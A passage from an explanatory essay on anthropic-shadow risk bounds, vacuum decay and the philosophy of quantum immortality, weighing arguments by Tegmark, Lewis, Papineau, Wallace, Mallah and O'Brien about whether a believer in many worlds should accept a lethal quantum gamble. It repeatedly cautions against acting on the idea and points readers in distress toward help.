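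| Standard | Shortest average interval, from formation date | Shortest average interval, from survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Tegmark and Bostrom's limits are therefore too cautious for vacuum decay. For catastrophes that can happen only after a planet has formed, the relevant record is the Earth's 4.6 billion years. The same reasoning then gives a minimum of 1.5 billion years at the 95% standard.

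### If the vacuum can decay

Both columns of the table treat the danger as constant, which is a poor assumption for vacuum decay. A bubble that started anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, would already have destroyed us. That region grows as the universe ages, so the danger grows too. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) calculates that the rate of decay in the distant future will be about 56 times its past average. If we assume that we have not been extremely lucky, the age of the universe then suggests an average future wait before decay of at least about 250 million years, rather than 14 billion.

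Physicists routinely use our survival in this way to test theories of the Higgs field, whose properties determine whether the vacuum is stable. They reject a theory if it implies that many bubbles should have formed in our past light cone. *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (2018) acknowledges that one could defend such a theory by saying that observers exist only where no bubble has struck. It proposes a further test that avoids this objection, in which an experimenter waits a year. If no bubble arrives, that is evidence against theories that made one very likely in that year.

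A one-year record gives a limit on the rate of bubble formation about 3.6 billion times weaker than a record covering the age of the universe. But that rate depends so steeply on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark that a physicist who fully accepted the anthropic shadow could still rule out almost the same range of masses. She would also find it hard to explain why surviving next year should count as evidence when surviving last year doesn't, since she was alive at the start of both.

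### Risks that people create

None of these limits applies to a danger newer than the record, such as nuclear weapons, because our ancestors survived those 200,000 years without facing it. For the roughly 80 years since 1945, the same formula gives a limit of almost 3% a year at the 1 in 10 level and about 16% at the one in a million level. For a ten-year-old technology, the 1 in 10 limit is about 20% a year.

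Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made extinction risks are now much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, his lower figure still implies an extinction risk that year more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000 for annual natural risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction in the coming century. A natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would add up to about 1 in 870 over the same period.

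Colliders are a partial exception, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom started from their limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven safety study had found that natural triggers were at least 1,000 times more frequent than the collider's, so they divided the limit by 1,000 and got a risk of at most one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that the study's most conservative assumptions support dividing only by 10, and that nobody had shown those assumptions to be improbable enough to ignore. He also disputed that one in a trillion was reassuringly small for an accident that would kill everyone and prevent all future generations.

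Modern conditions have changed some natural dangers. An airborne disease that once would have killed a single isolated group can now spread around the world, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the figure of 1 in 870,000 does not account for how such threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. The old record is still of some use in these cases, because it shows how much of the danger would have to be new. If the risk of extinction from a natural disease is now 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied that risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the strictest limit is right.

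## Why would many worlds make survival seem certain?

On the many-worlds interpretation, someone whom a quantum event kills on one branch is still alive on another. Since the dead experience nothing, several physicists and philosophers have concluded that this person should be certain of surviving. The argument depends on the surviving branch, as nobody expects to live through a pandemic just because the dead experience nothing. It is a thought experiment, and even writers who take it seriously warn that it gives nobody a reason to risk their life.

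### From Everett to David Lewis

Everett may have been the first to think of quantum immortality, though he published nothing about it. One biographer, Eugene Shikhovtsev, reports that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, but another, Peter Byrne, thinks this is unlikely. The first published mention may be in a 1986 book by the physicist Euan Squires, according to *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009), a long attack on the idea.

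*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts Squires's argument that if there is no life after death, nobody can observe their own instant death. The subject can then observe only survival, so the probability of survival is 1 from the subject's point of view.

Hans Moravec published a version at about the same time. A decade later, his *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) extended the idea from quantum branches to every possible world. He argues that while we are alive, the simplest way for our consciousness to continue is for the familiar laws of physics to keep operating, so we find those laws stable. When the brain fails, the same laws can keep us conscious only through ever greater coincidences, and some other kind of world becomes the simplest one that contains us. He is sure that we go on, because "we will always find ourselves in worlds where we exist", but he can't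 guess what the next world is like.

Max Tegmark made the thought experiment famous in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). He was looking for an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from theories in which a measurement has only one outcome, and this was the only one he could think of. Physicists normally convert amplitudes into probabilities when they become aware of a result. Tegmark argued that this method fails for a subject who will be dead on one branch before she can notice anything. He wrote that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event, so the many-worlds prediction is that she will find herself alive with "100% certainty". He added that, after several repetitions, her assistant will find her dead on almost all branches.

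The philosophers Peter Lewis and David Lewis then asked what such a subject could rationally expect. Peter Lewis (2000) meant the argument as an objection to the "many minds" version of Everett's theory. If the theory implies that people should join Schrödinger's cat in its box, where a quantum event has an even chance of killing them, that counts against the theory. David Lewis took up the question in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, which was published in 2004, after his death. He also rejected many worlds, mainly because he thought it could not make sense of probability, but he did not count its implications about death as evidence against it. Papineau (2003) points out in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* that David Lewis saw these implications only as a reason to wish the theory were false.

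### The missing step

The argument common to these versions runs as follows:

1. Every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each on its own branch.
2. Nobody experiences being dead.
3. On at least one branch there is a continuer, someone who is alive afterwards and remembers being the subject.
4. Therefore, the subject should expect to be alive.

Premise 2 is just as true in a single world, but there it persuades hardly anyone to disregard death. Many worlds adds premise 3, which guarantees that the subject will have a continuer in some branch. But the three premises don't determine how strongly she should expect any outcome. If the branch with her continuer has a weight of 1/2, expecting to survive with probability 1/2 is consistent with all three.

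The certainty comes from the renormaliser's step of rescaling, which has to be added between 3 and 4. If *w* is the weight of one branch on which the subject is alive, and *S* is the total weight of all such branches, she expects to find herself on that branch with a probability of

*w*/*S*

With one surviving branch of weight 1/2, this is 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1. Tegmark's paper doesn't include such a calculation, but its conclusion depends on one. Peter Lewis made the step explicit, writing that the usual probabilities "need to be renormalized until they sum to one" when the subject has successors for only some of the outcomes. Papineau calls this renormalisation premature, and Wallace also rejects it.

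David Lewis defended the step most carefully. He called branch weight "intensity" and held that a believer in many worlds should match expectations to intensities. But he took these to be expectations of experience. Since there is no experience of being dead, he concluded that it "should never be expected to any degree at all" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, a 2007 blog post). He therefore proposed dividing one's expectations among the branches in which one survives and ignoring the rest.

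The blog post suggests resisting this by holding that a person can fail to expect any further experience without expecting to experience nothingness. If so, a subject with a 1/2 weight of dying could give half of her expectation to the branch where she survives and leave the other half unassigned. Lewis is right that she can't expect to experience being dead, but it doesn't follow that she must give all her expectation to surviving.

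Lewis's proposal also seems to conflict with his own Principal Principle, the rule of matching belief to known chances that Thomas's coin-tosser follows, because it makes a subject certain of surviving an event with a 50% chance of killing her. Ćirković argues in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* that this conflict is an illusion produced by badly defined terms, and that believers in many worlds can go on matching belief to chance. The physicist David Deutsch, a leading defender of many worlds, has said that certainty of survival doesn't follow from quantum theory alone. It requires the further assumption that decision-makers should ignore the histories from which they are absent, and Deutsch guesses that this assumption is false.

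### Why ordinary deaths don't qualify

Someone who accepts the missing step still can't apply it to most deaths. After popular articles about his paper brought him a lot of letters, Tegmark posted a cautionary note, which Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, a popular book on many worlds, reprints. It gives three conditions that the thought experiment has to meet:

- A quantum event must decide the outcome, so that the subject really is both alive and dead afterwards.
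- The subject must die, or at least lose consciousness, before she can become aware of the outcome.
- The event must be virtually certain to kill her if it does not spare her, and not merely injure her.

Tegmark observes that most accidents and common causes of death clearly fail to meet all three conditions. The need for a quantum event excludes dangers whose outcome is already settled, because the subject then meets the same fate on practically every branch. Bruce doubts that this excludes much, because tiny quantum differences quickly grow into large ones in chaotic systems, so almost any process that looks random will turn out differently on different branches.

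The requirement of speed excludes far more cases. Illness usually gives weeks or years of warning, and a branch on which someone knows that she is dying is full of experiences, so it counts even under David Lewis's rule. A delay matters even if she doesn't know. If a few minutes pass between the event and the death, there are doomed and safe versions of her during those minutes, none of whom knows which she is. If the doomed branches have most of the weight, each version should think that she is probably about to die. Bruce writes that he would be terrified. To avoid this complication, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* considers only cases with no delay, such as vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming.

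Near-certain death matters because the rescaling magnifies the probability of every outcome the subject survives, including injury. Suppose she escapes unharmed on branches with a combined weight of 1 in 100 million, and survives with terrible injuries on branches with a combined weight of 1 in 100. Once she ignores the branches on which she dies, the odds are a million to one that she will be badly injured. Real dangers injure people far more often than one time in 100, so by the argument's own arithmetic, almost all their survivors should expect a much worse life.

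### From one event to every danger

Quantum suicide concerns a single idealised event. Quantum immortality extends the conclusion to every cause of death, on the grounds that the subject always survives on some branch, however slight. Mallah describes all threats as quantum threats in this sense.

Bruce illustrates this with a pedestrian who steps in front of a truck. One more photon reaching her eye might have made her notice the truck in time. Even at the last instant, the air molecules around her might all happen to push her aside, at odds of perhaps 1 in 10^100. These branches have almost no weight, but *w*/*S* does not reflect how small *S* is. A subject who ignores the branches without survivors will expect to live whether the other branches carry half of the total weight or 1 part in 10^100.

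David Lewis pointed out that surviving this way would be bad for the subject. Suppose an accident kills her in branches with 90% of the weight, injures her badly in branches with 9% and leaves her unharmed in branches with 1%. If she excludes the branches where she dies and rescales the rest, her chance of injury is 90% and her chance of escaping unharmed is 10%. After three such accidents, her chance of never having been injured is 1 in 1,000. As age and illness add further dangers, she should mostly expect what Lewis called "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He compared her fate to that of the Struldbruggs, the people in *Gulliver's Travels* who grow ever older and more infirm but cannot die.

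When asked whether he feared this, Deutsch replied that in the vast majority of histories in which he lives a very long time, he will be in reasonable health, thanks to advances in medicine. Bruce was not entirely reassured, because the existence of many healthy versions of himself elsewhere would not comfort the version who had just been hit by a truck.

Both have a point, because the answer depends on when one rescales. Suppose a woman is 40, and doctors learn to cure ageing on branches with 1% of the weight, where she is healthy at 200. On the other 99%, she develops a fatal illness at 85, but on a millionth of that 99% she survives it and is alive at 200 in ruined health. If she rescales once, over all the branches on which she is alive at 200, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that she will be healthy. If she rescales at each danger, she should first be 99% confident of falling ill, since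 she is alive at 84 on every branch. She should then be certain of surviving the illness, which makes her 99% confident of ending up in ruined health. Lewis's proposal leaves open which calculation to use, so accepting it doesn't settle what she should expect.

Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, disputes the grim corollary while accepting Lewis's assumptions for the sake of argument. He thinks two other futures have most of the weight. In one, the subject never becomes very ill. In the other, she lives forever but is unconscious except for extremely brief moments that she does not remember. The healthy future follows most naturally from rescaling once, over a whole life.

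None of these forecasts is a reason to take a risk. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, gives the idea of immortality a 50% chance of being right, but calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because if it were true, an attempt would probably cause injury and more suffering rather than end it. He urges any reader considering suicide to seek professional help. Mallah regards the idea as a dangerous fallacy and says losing half of one's branch weight is equivalent, for practical purposes, to a 50% chance of death. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre has written that letting the possibility guide any life-or-death decision would be extremely foolish and selfish. Tegmark himself came to think the subject should expect only the ordinary chance of survival.

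### Minds that fade

Tegmark never believed in quantum immortality, even when he accepted the argument about a single sudden event. In a comment that Mallah quotes, he grants that if the argument worked for every kind of death, he should expect to become the oldest person on the planet. He thinks it doesn't, because people seldom go from full awareness to none in one step. As brain cells fail, a person can remain aware but less and less so, until very little awareness is left. Bruce reports that Wallace makes a similar point about space. Consciousness probably belongs to large groups of neurons rather than to any single point, so half a brain can continue on a branch where the other half has been destroyed, and later a thousand neurons can continue on a branch where the rest are gone.

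On this view, a dying person could ignore every branch without experience and still expect to fade away, since the faint branches greatly outnumber the ones with a miraculous recovery. There is also a deeper difficulty for the rescaling itself. Suppose that after a severe illness the subject is fully aware on 1% of the weight and confused on 4%, has a bare flicker of awareness on 15%, and has none on 80%. What she should expect depends on what counts as surviving:

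| What counts as surviving | Weight of those branches | Chance of full awareness after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Full awareness | 1% | 100% |
| At least confused awareness | 5% | 20% |
| At least a flicker of awareness | 20% | 5% |

Physics doesn't determine which row to use. The border between a damaged mind and no mind may be as vague as the border between a few grains of sand and a heap, in which case "the branches on which she survives" have no definite total weight. Ordinary reasoning doesn't require a definite total. A doctor can describe the patient's prospects completely by giving the four figures, without deciding which of them to call survival. But someone who divides by *S* has to decide, and in this example the choice changes the answer by a factor of 20.

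A defender could avoid drawing a line by counting each branch in proportion to how aware the subject is on it. If confusion counts for a half and a flicker for a tenth, the chance of full awareness is 22%. But those fractions are as arbitrary as any line. By counting this way, the defender also concedes that a person's awareness can shrink on a single branch without anything making up for it, so it is hard to see why awareness lost across branches must be made up. Mallah told Tegmark much the same thing. In his view, we are mortal because the fully conscious branches have less and less weight over time, not because of the faint branches, which neither add to nor take away from the fully conscious ones.

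The vague border does little harm to the idealised thought experiment, in which every branch contains either an unharmed subject or a dead one. It is a problem for the extension to ordinary deaths, which also has trouble with dreamless sleep. A patient under a general anaesthetic has no experiences for some hours, yet nobody thinks she should expect to stay awake. A defender of the extension can reply that she will wake later, and that the person who wakes is her continuer. The defender then has to say how long the gap can be, and whether the continuer has to be connected to her at all.

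### Copies in a very large universe

Some believers in immortality answer that no connection is needed. In their view, a person survives as long as a mind that could be the next stage of hers exists somewhere, at any time. This view does not require quantum mechanics. Turchin calls the general idea "multiverse immortality" and distinguishes three versions. The next stage might be on another quantum branch, in a distant region of space, or in a later cycle of a universe that repeats itself with small variations.

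The version that relies on distant space requires a universe large and varied enough to repeat people. A human brain contains a finite number of atoms and can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. If space is infinite and matter is arranged differently from place to place, every state should occur again somewhere. Tegmark has estimated that the nearest exact copy of any person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. Some copies must also escape death, since they might otherwise all die in the same way. Turchin imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. In a sufficiently varied universe, another pilot with exactly the same experiences is rescued by aliens or, more probably, wakes up and finds that the fall was a dream.

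The argument also needs a theory of personal identity on which such a copy would be the same person. Turchin sets out how the two requirements combine:

| What makes a later mind the same person | Many worlds | Very large universe | Only the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the same information | Immortality | Immortality | No immortality |
| An unbroken chain of causes | Immortality | No immortality | No immortality |

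A mind on another branch grew out of the subject's own past, so it passes either test. The pilot who wakes from a dream has no such link to the one who burns. Turchin compares her to the traveller in a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine scans a person on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars. He argues that anyone willing to travel that way should accept distant copies too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the copy on Mars exists only if someone steps into the machine, while the distant pilot would have woken up whether or not the other pilot died.

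Mallah uses distant copies to argue the opposite. He imagines a vast number of planets with matching people on them, all facing the same danger, which kills half of them. Each is a separate person, and the deaths don't affect the survivors. Yet rescaling would require the survivors' share of consciousness to double at that moment. Rescaling would also have to work in reverse. If one man called Bob lived long ago, and a million planets have since produced exact copies of him, the million Bobs would have to share one man's worth of consciousness.

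Mallah argues that copies should be measured by how densely they are spread through space, and that this density falls by half even in an infinite universe. This is his reply to a believer who might say that no copies are lost in such a universe, since half of an infinite number is still infinite. Without a measure of this kind, he argues, people would have no reason to think that they are products of evolution. An infinite universe also contains minds that formed by pure chance, with false memories of a past. They are far rarer than evolved minds in any given region, but there are infinitely many of both.

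## Should a believer in many worlds accept a lethal gamble?

Suppose a woman with $300,000 agrees to a gamble, settled while she sleeps by a quantum measurement that acts as a fair coin. On heads she wakes with $600,000, and on tails a device kills her in her sleep. On the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, each on branches with half the weight, and every successor she has the next morning is twice as rich. If she refuses, she wakes on all the branches with $300,000.

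Let her value waking with $300,000 at 100, waking with $600,000 at 104 and being dead at 0. If she counts every branch by its weight, accepting is worth

½ × 104 + ½ × 0 = 52

Refusing is worth more, at 100, so she refuses. She would accept only if the branches in which she dies had less than 1/26 of the weight. If she instead leaves out those branches and rescales the rest, as the argument for quantum immortality requires, accepting is worth 104, so she accepts, and she would also accept at far worse odds. Bruce describes a lottery player who arranges to die unless a single ticket wins, at odds of about 100 million to 1, so that every surviving version of the player is rich.

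### Death at zero and death left out

Leaving death out of the sum has a different effect from giving it a value of zero, even if the dead experience nothing. The first sum gave death a value of zero, but death still carried half of the weight, which lowered the result. Leaving death out removes that weight.

The zero is also arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. If the woman sets it at her present life instead, waking with $600,000 is worth 4 and being dead is worth −100. Her choice depends on whether she counts death, not on where she puts the zero:

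| What has a value of zero | Death counted | Death left out |
|---|---|---|
| Being dead | Accept 52, refuse 100 | Accept 104, refuse 100 |
| Waking with $300,000 | Accept −48, refuse 0 | Accept 4, refuse 0 |

No other fixed value for death can reproduce the choices of someone who leaves death out of her calculation, either. She is indifferent between waking with $600,000 on every branch and waking with it on half of them while dying on the rest. If she were counting death, she would have to give it the same value as $600,000, which is 104. But she is also indifferent when the amount is $300,000, which would put the value of death at 100.

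She ranks her options by the average quality of her surviving successors' lives, however little weight those lives have. An option therefore ranks higher if its worst-off successors die. If she is offered ordinary double or nothing, in which tails leaves her penniless, a life she values at 90, the average is 97 and she turns the bet down. Yet she accepts the version that kills her on tails. The heads branches are the same in both bets and have the same weight, so the bets differ only in whether she is poor or dead on tails.

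Bruce argues that if this reasoning were sound, everyone on Earth should guarantee everlasting bliss by wearing a cap that detects unhappiness, linked to a system that would painlessly destroy the whole planet as soon as one person was sad.

### Outcomes that nobody experiences

Peter Lewis argued that a believer in many worlds should join Schrödinger's cat in its box. Papineau replies that this conclusion depends on weighing only the outcomes that a living successor will experience. If the believer also weighs outcomes in which she has no successor, she should stay out of the box, just as she should in a single world. So Papineau looks for a reason to prefer Lewis's way of weighing outcomes.

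Papineau thinks it is plainly false that only experiences have value, because he could reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody will ever see it. He also argues that death doesn't need a negative value to count against the gamble. If a future is valuable because it contains the gambler's experiences, a future without them is worth less, and the calculation needs only such comparisons. And if outcomes without experience didn't matter, people in a single world could ignore the risk of death too.

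Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, supports the first of these points. Decision theory concerns what an agent cares about when she chooses, which may include more than her own future experiences. For example, someone can act now to make a child happy years later. Price imagines creatures so short-lived that all their decisions resemble those we make on our deathbeds. Decision theory would still apply to them, although none of them would live to see any of the results.

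Another possible reason for leaving death out is that the woman is certain to survive. Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. When her successor wakes, she should be certain of having survived, because she is then on a branch where that has happened. But the woman deciding whether to accept is not yet on that branch, and relative to the branch she is on, survival has a probability of 1/2. Papineau sees no reason for her to adopt her successor's certainty in advance.

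Papineau grants that a gambler could sensibly ignore the outcomes in which she dies if branches existed only where there were minds to experience them, because there would then be no branch on which she is dead, at least if nobody else were there. Some versions of the "many minds" theory come close to this, but on the usual many-worlds view physical processes separate the branches whether or not anyone is watching. Papineau adds that making branches depend on minds would hardly be reassuring, since it would imply that an action likely to destroy all sentient life is not dangerous.

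### Betting odds from branch weight

Papineau assumes that branch weight should guide choice, and says that nobody has a good justification for following chances in a single world either. Wallace (2009) tries to supply a justification for many worlds in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. He builds on work by Deutsch and starts from rules of rational preference that don't mention probability.

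Suppose a measurement has two results of equal weight. One bet pays a prize on the first result, and another pays the same prize on the second. If the agent then erased the record of the result, keeping only the prize or the lack of one, both bets would lead to the same physical state. Since she cares about the prize and not the record, she should be indifferent between them. For unequal weights, Wallace splits the heavier branch. A result with a weight of 2/3 becomes two branches of 1/3 each, so a prize on it is worth as much as a prize on two out of three equal branches. By extending this argument, he concludes that a rational agent must bet as if branch weights were probabilities, so she may ignore an outcome only if its weight is zero.

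The woman who ignores death therefore has to reject one of Wallace's rules, probably diachronic consistency. This rule says that an agent should prefer now what her future selves on each branch will prefer. In the $300,000 gamble, she is asleep after the coin lands tails and before the device acts, but people keep their preferences while they sleep, and she would rather wake with $600,000 than die. When she decides to gamble, she gives that preference no weight. Wallace defends the rule by arguing that branching happens constantly, so an agent always in conflict with her future selves could hardly act.

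Several critics reject the derivation:

- *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal argument mostly correct, but objects that the case for being indifferent to extra branching relies on an ambiguity in the word "reward".
- Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, discussing an earlier version, argues that treating outcomes of equal weight as equally likely already assumes the Born rule.
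- *Against Many Worlds* (2026) points out that people whom a philosopher tells to be rational in a particular way may ask why. The philosopher can't answer that it will probably bring them success, because the argument has not yet established what "probably" means.
- *One world versus many* (2009) raises a practical problem. A branch with a weight of 10^−25 and a value of −10^30 would lower the value of a bet by 100,000, so anyone who weighs branches this way has to study very unlikely disasters before making an ordinary choice.

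These objections may well undermine the proof, but they don't help the woman who ignores the branches on which she dies. She compares the remaining branches by rescaling their weights, and she can't justify that if branch weights shouldn't guide her choices.

Wallace has another argument, which doesn't depend on the proof. If the impossibility of experiencing oblivion were reason enough not to expect death, people in a single world shouldn't expect to die either. Mark O'Brien reports this argument in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), along with Wallace's admission that he has no conclusive objection. O'Brien replies that people in a single world, unlike the woman, have no guaranteed successor. On the view of personal identity that he takes Wallace to favour, her successor continues her mental life unbroken, and the gamble only prevents her from splitting in two. This is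 a fair answer to Wallace's argument as it stands, but whether failing to split matters as much as dying depends on what she values.

### Losers and winners

The physicist Sean Carroll, another defender of many worlds, relies less on formal argument. As O'Brien recounts, Carroll observes that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting, apart from any grief it would cause. A believer in many worlds thinks the branch where it happens is as real as any other. Carroll adds that after a bet, the self who lost a dollar has little reason to be pleased that another self won a million, because they are now different people and one's gains don't make up for the other's losses.

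This would go too far if it banned trade-offs, because staking a dollar on a fair coin to win a million is an excellent bet whether there is one world or many. Carroll's point is more persuasive about the time after the toss, when the winner and the loser lead separate lives. Before the toss, the woman can weigh the winner's gain against the loser's loss, but she has to count the loss to do so.

Price raises a similar worry with an imagined case. A shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to grow a replacement. He is happy to accept until he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. Learning that the copy is on another branch with very low weight makes him no happier. He suggests that a reasonable believer in many worlds might treat her successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let any of them fall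 below some minimum in exchange for modest gains to the rest.

Wallace replies that she can do much of this within his theory by giving bad outcomes a lower value. She would break his rules only if she absolutely refused to let anyone suffer in any branch, however small its weight. Either approach makes the lethal gamble look worse if she regards being killed as a harm to the self who dies. But Price's argument also gives some support to accepting the gamble, because he maintains that rationality doesn't dictate what anyone should care about. One of his examples of a possible preference is to trade the number of one's successors for their quality, as in quantum Russian roulette.

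### The people she leaves behind

On the tails branches, somebody will find the woman dead in the morning. Her family and friends there are as real as those on the heads branches, and they will have experiences, most of them terrible. Even someone who thinks that only experiences matter has to count their grief. Suppose she values the harm to them at −20. If she leaves her own death out of account but counts this harm by its weight, accepting is worth

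104 − ½ × 20 = 94

This is less than 100, so she refuses. Any harm to other people that she counts as a loss of more than 8 points is enough to make her refuse.

Concern for those left behind settles the matter for most people, but Bruce finds it disturbingly weak as a believer's only reason to refuse. It does not apply to someone with no dependants, and it disappears if the device kills everyone at once, because nobody is left to grieve. Mallah, who has argued with many believers online, reports that this concern is their main reason for never acting on the idea. Fear of a botched attempt and doubts about many worlds come next, and doubts about the reasoning itself come last. He also warns that the idea could excuse killing other people, since a murderer could tell himself that his victim will live on somewhere else and may even be better off there.

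Taking other branches seriously is more naturally a reason for caution. In the interview *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Wallace discusses a driver who gets home safely while drunk. If many worlds is true, he killed someone on some other branches, and the suffering there is just as real. Realising this might reasonably make a person more averse to risk. But Wallace thinks the theory mostly shouldn't change how we act, because anyone who had thought clearly about unlikely disasters would already have been very worried about them.

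### O'Brien's two questions

O'Brien defends the woman who accepts the gamble, at least in the idealised case where death is instantaneous. He agrees with Papineau that people can care about things they will never experience. But he argues that when a rational agent assesses the value she gets from her own experience, she should consider only her living successors. She can still care about her garden and her family in the usual way.

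He then separates two meanings of "What should I expect?" In the objective sense, she is asking what will happen, and by the Born rule she will be dead on half of the branches by weight. In the subjective sense, she is asking which futures she should expect to find herself in. O'Brien treats this as a question about what her successors will experience, given that she will have some. He compares it to someone asking what sort of home they could provide if they had a child. They set the childless futures aside because the question isn't about them, rather than giving those futures a value of zero.

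On this account, someone who believes in quantum immortality accepts the Born rule for the objective question but cares about the subjective one. O'Brien therefore rejects Papineau's charge of premature renormalisation. He adds that the charge depends on there being an objective probability of survival for her expectations to match, whereas on many worlds every outcome happens. The two sides disagree about how branch weights should affect expectations.

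O'Brien similarly complains that Wallace's proof "begins too late". The proof shows how to rank gambles once the possible outcomes are listed, but the dispute is about whether being dead belongs on the list when a choice is purely self-interested. He doesn't think diachronic consistency can settle this, since most of the woman's successors in a long run of such gambles would be dead and have no preferences.

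Critics who still insist that she is making a mistake must, in O'Brien's view, accept at least one of two commitments:

- **A view about identity.** Perhaps each person is on a single branch from the beginning but doesn't know which. The woman could then be genuinely uncertain whether she is the one who will die, and branch weight could measure that uncertainty. But something beyond the physical and psychological facts would have to distinguish people who are exactly alike until the coin lands.
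- **A view about value.** Perhaps it is a basic truth that a rational person must care about every branch, including those without her. Nothing in physics supports this, and O'Brien says that the derivation of the Born rule doesn't need it.

He thinks both would be unwelcome to Carroll, Papineau and Wallace, who seem to want a world that contains little beyond the quantum state. He also thinks a critic can't appeal to the fact that people who ignore death tend to die, because that counts as failure only if they wanted to survive on as many branches as possible, rather than on at least one. A critic who accepts neither commitment must concede that there is no fact of the matter about whether the woman should expect to survive.

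O'Brien then offers a reason to favour quantum immortality anyway. In his story, the world comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have been running for over twenty years, physicists discover that they should trigger vacuum decay within minutes. Scientists conclude that many worlds is true and that everyone is constantly being destroyed on almost all branches. Those who expect to die are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades in a world that looks perfectly safe. Switching the reactors off would cause famine and war, so people leave them on, and most eventually come to believe in quantum immortality. O'Brien argues that if there is no objective answer, we may reasonably prefer the attitude that people could live with.

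### Which steps go through

O'Brien is right that the conditional question makes sense and that its answer is $600,000. But the woman's choice also affects how much weight her survivors will have. A patient might have to choose between an operation that 99% of people survive with a slight limp and one that 1% survive in perfect health. The second is better if the patient considers only their health after surviving, but nobody would choose on that basis alone. If many worlds is true and quantum events decide the outcome, some version of the patient survives either operation. That removes the fear that no version will live, but it isn't a reason to be indifferent between 99% of the weight and 1%.

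O'Brien's complaint about Wallace's proof is partly correct. If death comes at the moment of branching, as O'Brien supposes with vacuum decay, the woman has no future self on the fatal branch whose preferences she could override. Wallace states diachronic consistency in terms of what future selves prefer, so it doesn't apply there. It does apply to the $300,000 gamble, in which the coin lands before the device acts. O'Brien doubts that there is always a definite fact about when branching happens, but in this gamble it is about as clear as it could be that branching happens before death.

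The commitments he describes are easier to avoid than he suggests. As Price explains, the woman can care now about what happens on the tails branches without any theory of who she will be there. The critic also doesn't need a basic truth about what every rational person must value, only the fact that this woman minds dying. The premise that a rational agent should consider only her living successors is also a claim about what people must value, and physics supports it no better than its rival.

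O'Brien's story shows that survivors would probably get used to the danger. But people also get used to living beside volcanoes, and their calm is weak evidence about whether they should move. Only the survivors can get used to the danger, and on this theory they are a vanishingly small fraction of the people who were there when the reactors started. O'Brien acknowledges that his characters may be freak observers who are biased towards assuming that things will carry on as normal, but he treats their habits as a sign of what humans really care about. A preference is weak evidence of what someone really cares about if she adopts it because she can't bear the alternative.

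### A false belief or an unusual preference

Someone could accept the gamble for two different reasons, and an argument against one may not work against the other. One is that she may have a false belief about what death on one branch does for her on another. According to Mallah, believers in quantum suicide in effect imagine that consciousness follows one branch, picked at random from only those that continue. If that were so, she would lose none of her consciousness by dying on the tails branches, because it would all end up on the heads branches.

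The philosopher Paul Tappenden argued against Papineau that a person's expectations should differ from branch weight when death is one of the outcomes. Mallah answers that survivors gain no consciousness when others die, as with the matching people on distant planets.

Double or nothing is a good test for the false belief. If the woman thinks the lethal version gives her a better chance of waking up rich than the version that leaves her poor on tails, she is mistaken. In both versions, a living successor has $600,000 on exactly half of the branch weight.

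She might agree with all this and still want to accept, because she doesn't care how much weight her successors have as long as their lives go well. This preference would be unusual, but physics can't refute it. Mallah says much the same about preferences in general, but doubts that many people have this one. He asks believers questions such as whether they would rather relive some of their past exactly as it was or die, and has always concluded that they do want more conscious life. In his view, they accept the reasoning only because they confuse the share of survivors who see an outcome with the amount of life left.

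Someone might also accept the gamble because she thinks being dead is no worse than her present life. This reason doesn't depend on many worlds, since the gamble would look just as good to her if it were decided by an ordinary coin in a single world. Anyone who feels this way should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

The preference that does depend on many worlds gives no reason to stop after one gamble. A woman who cares only about how well her surviving successors live has the same reason to accept the gamble again every following night. If she wins ten times, she will have about $307 million on branches with less than a thousandth of the weight she started with, and she will be dead on all the others.

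## What could an agent infer from surviving if many worlds is true?

Suppose the woman with $300,000 takes the lethal gamble on ten nights and survives. Her chance of surviving was less than one in a thousand if each quantum coin had only one result, but if many worlds is true, some successor of hers was certain to survive. She may therefore think she has found strong evidence for many worlds.

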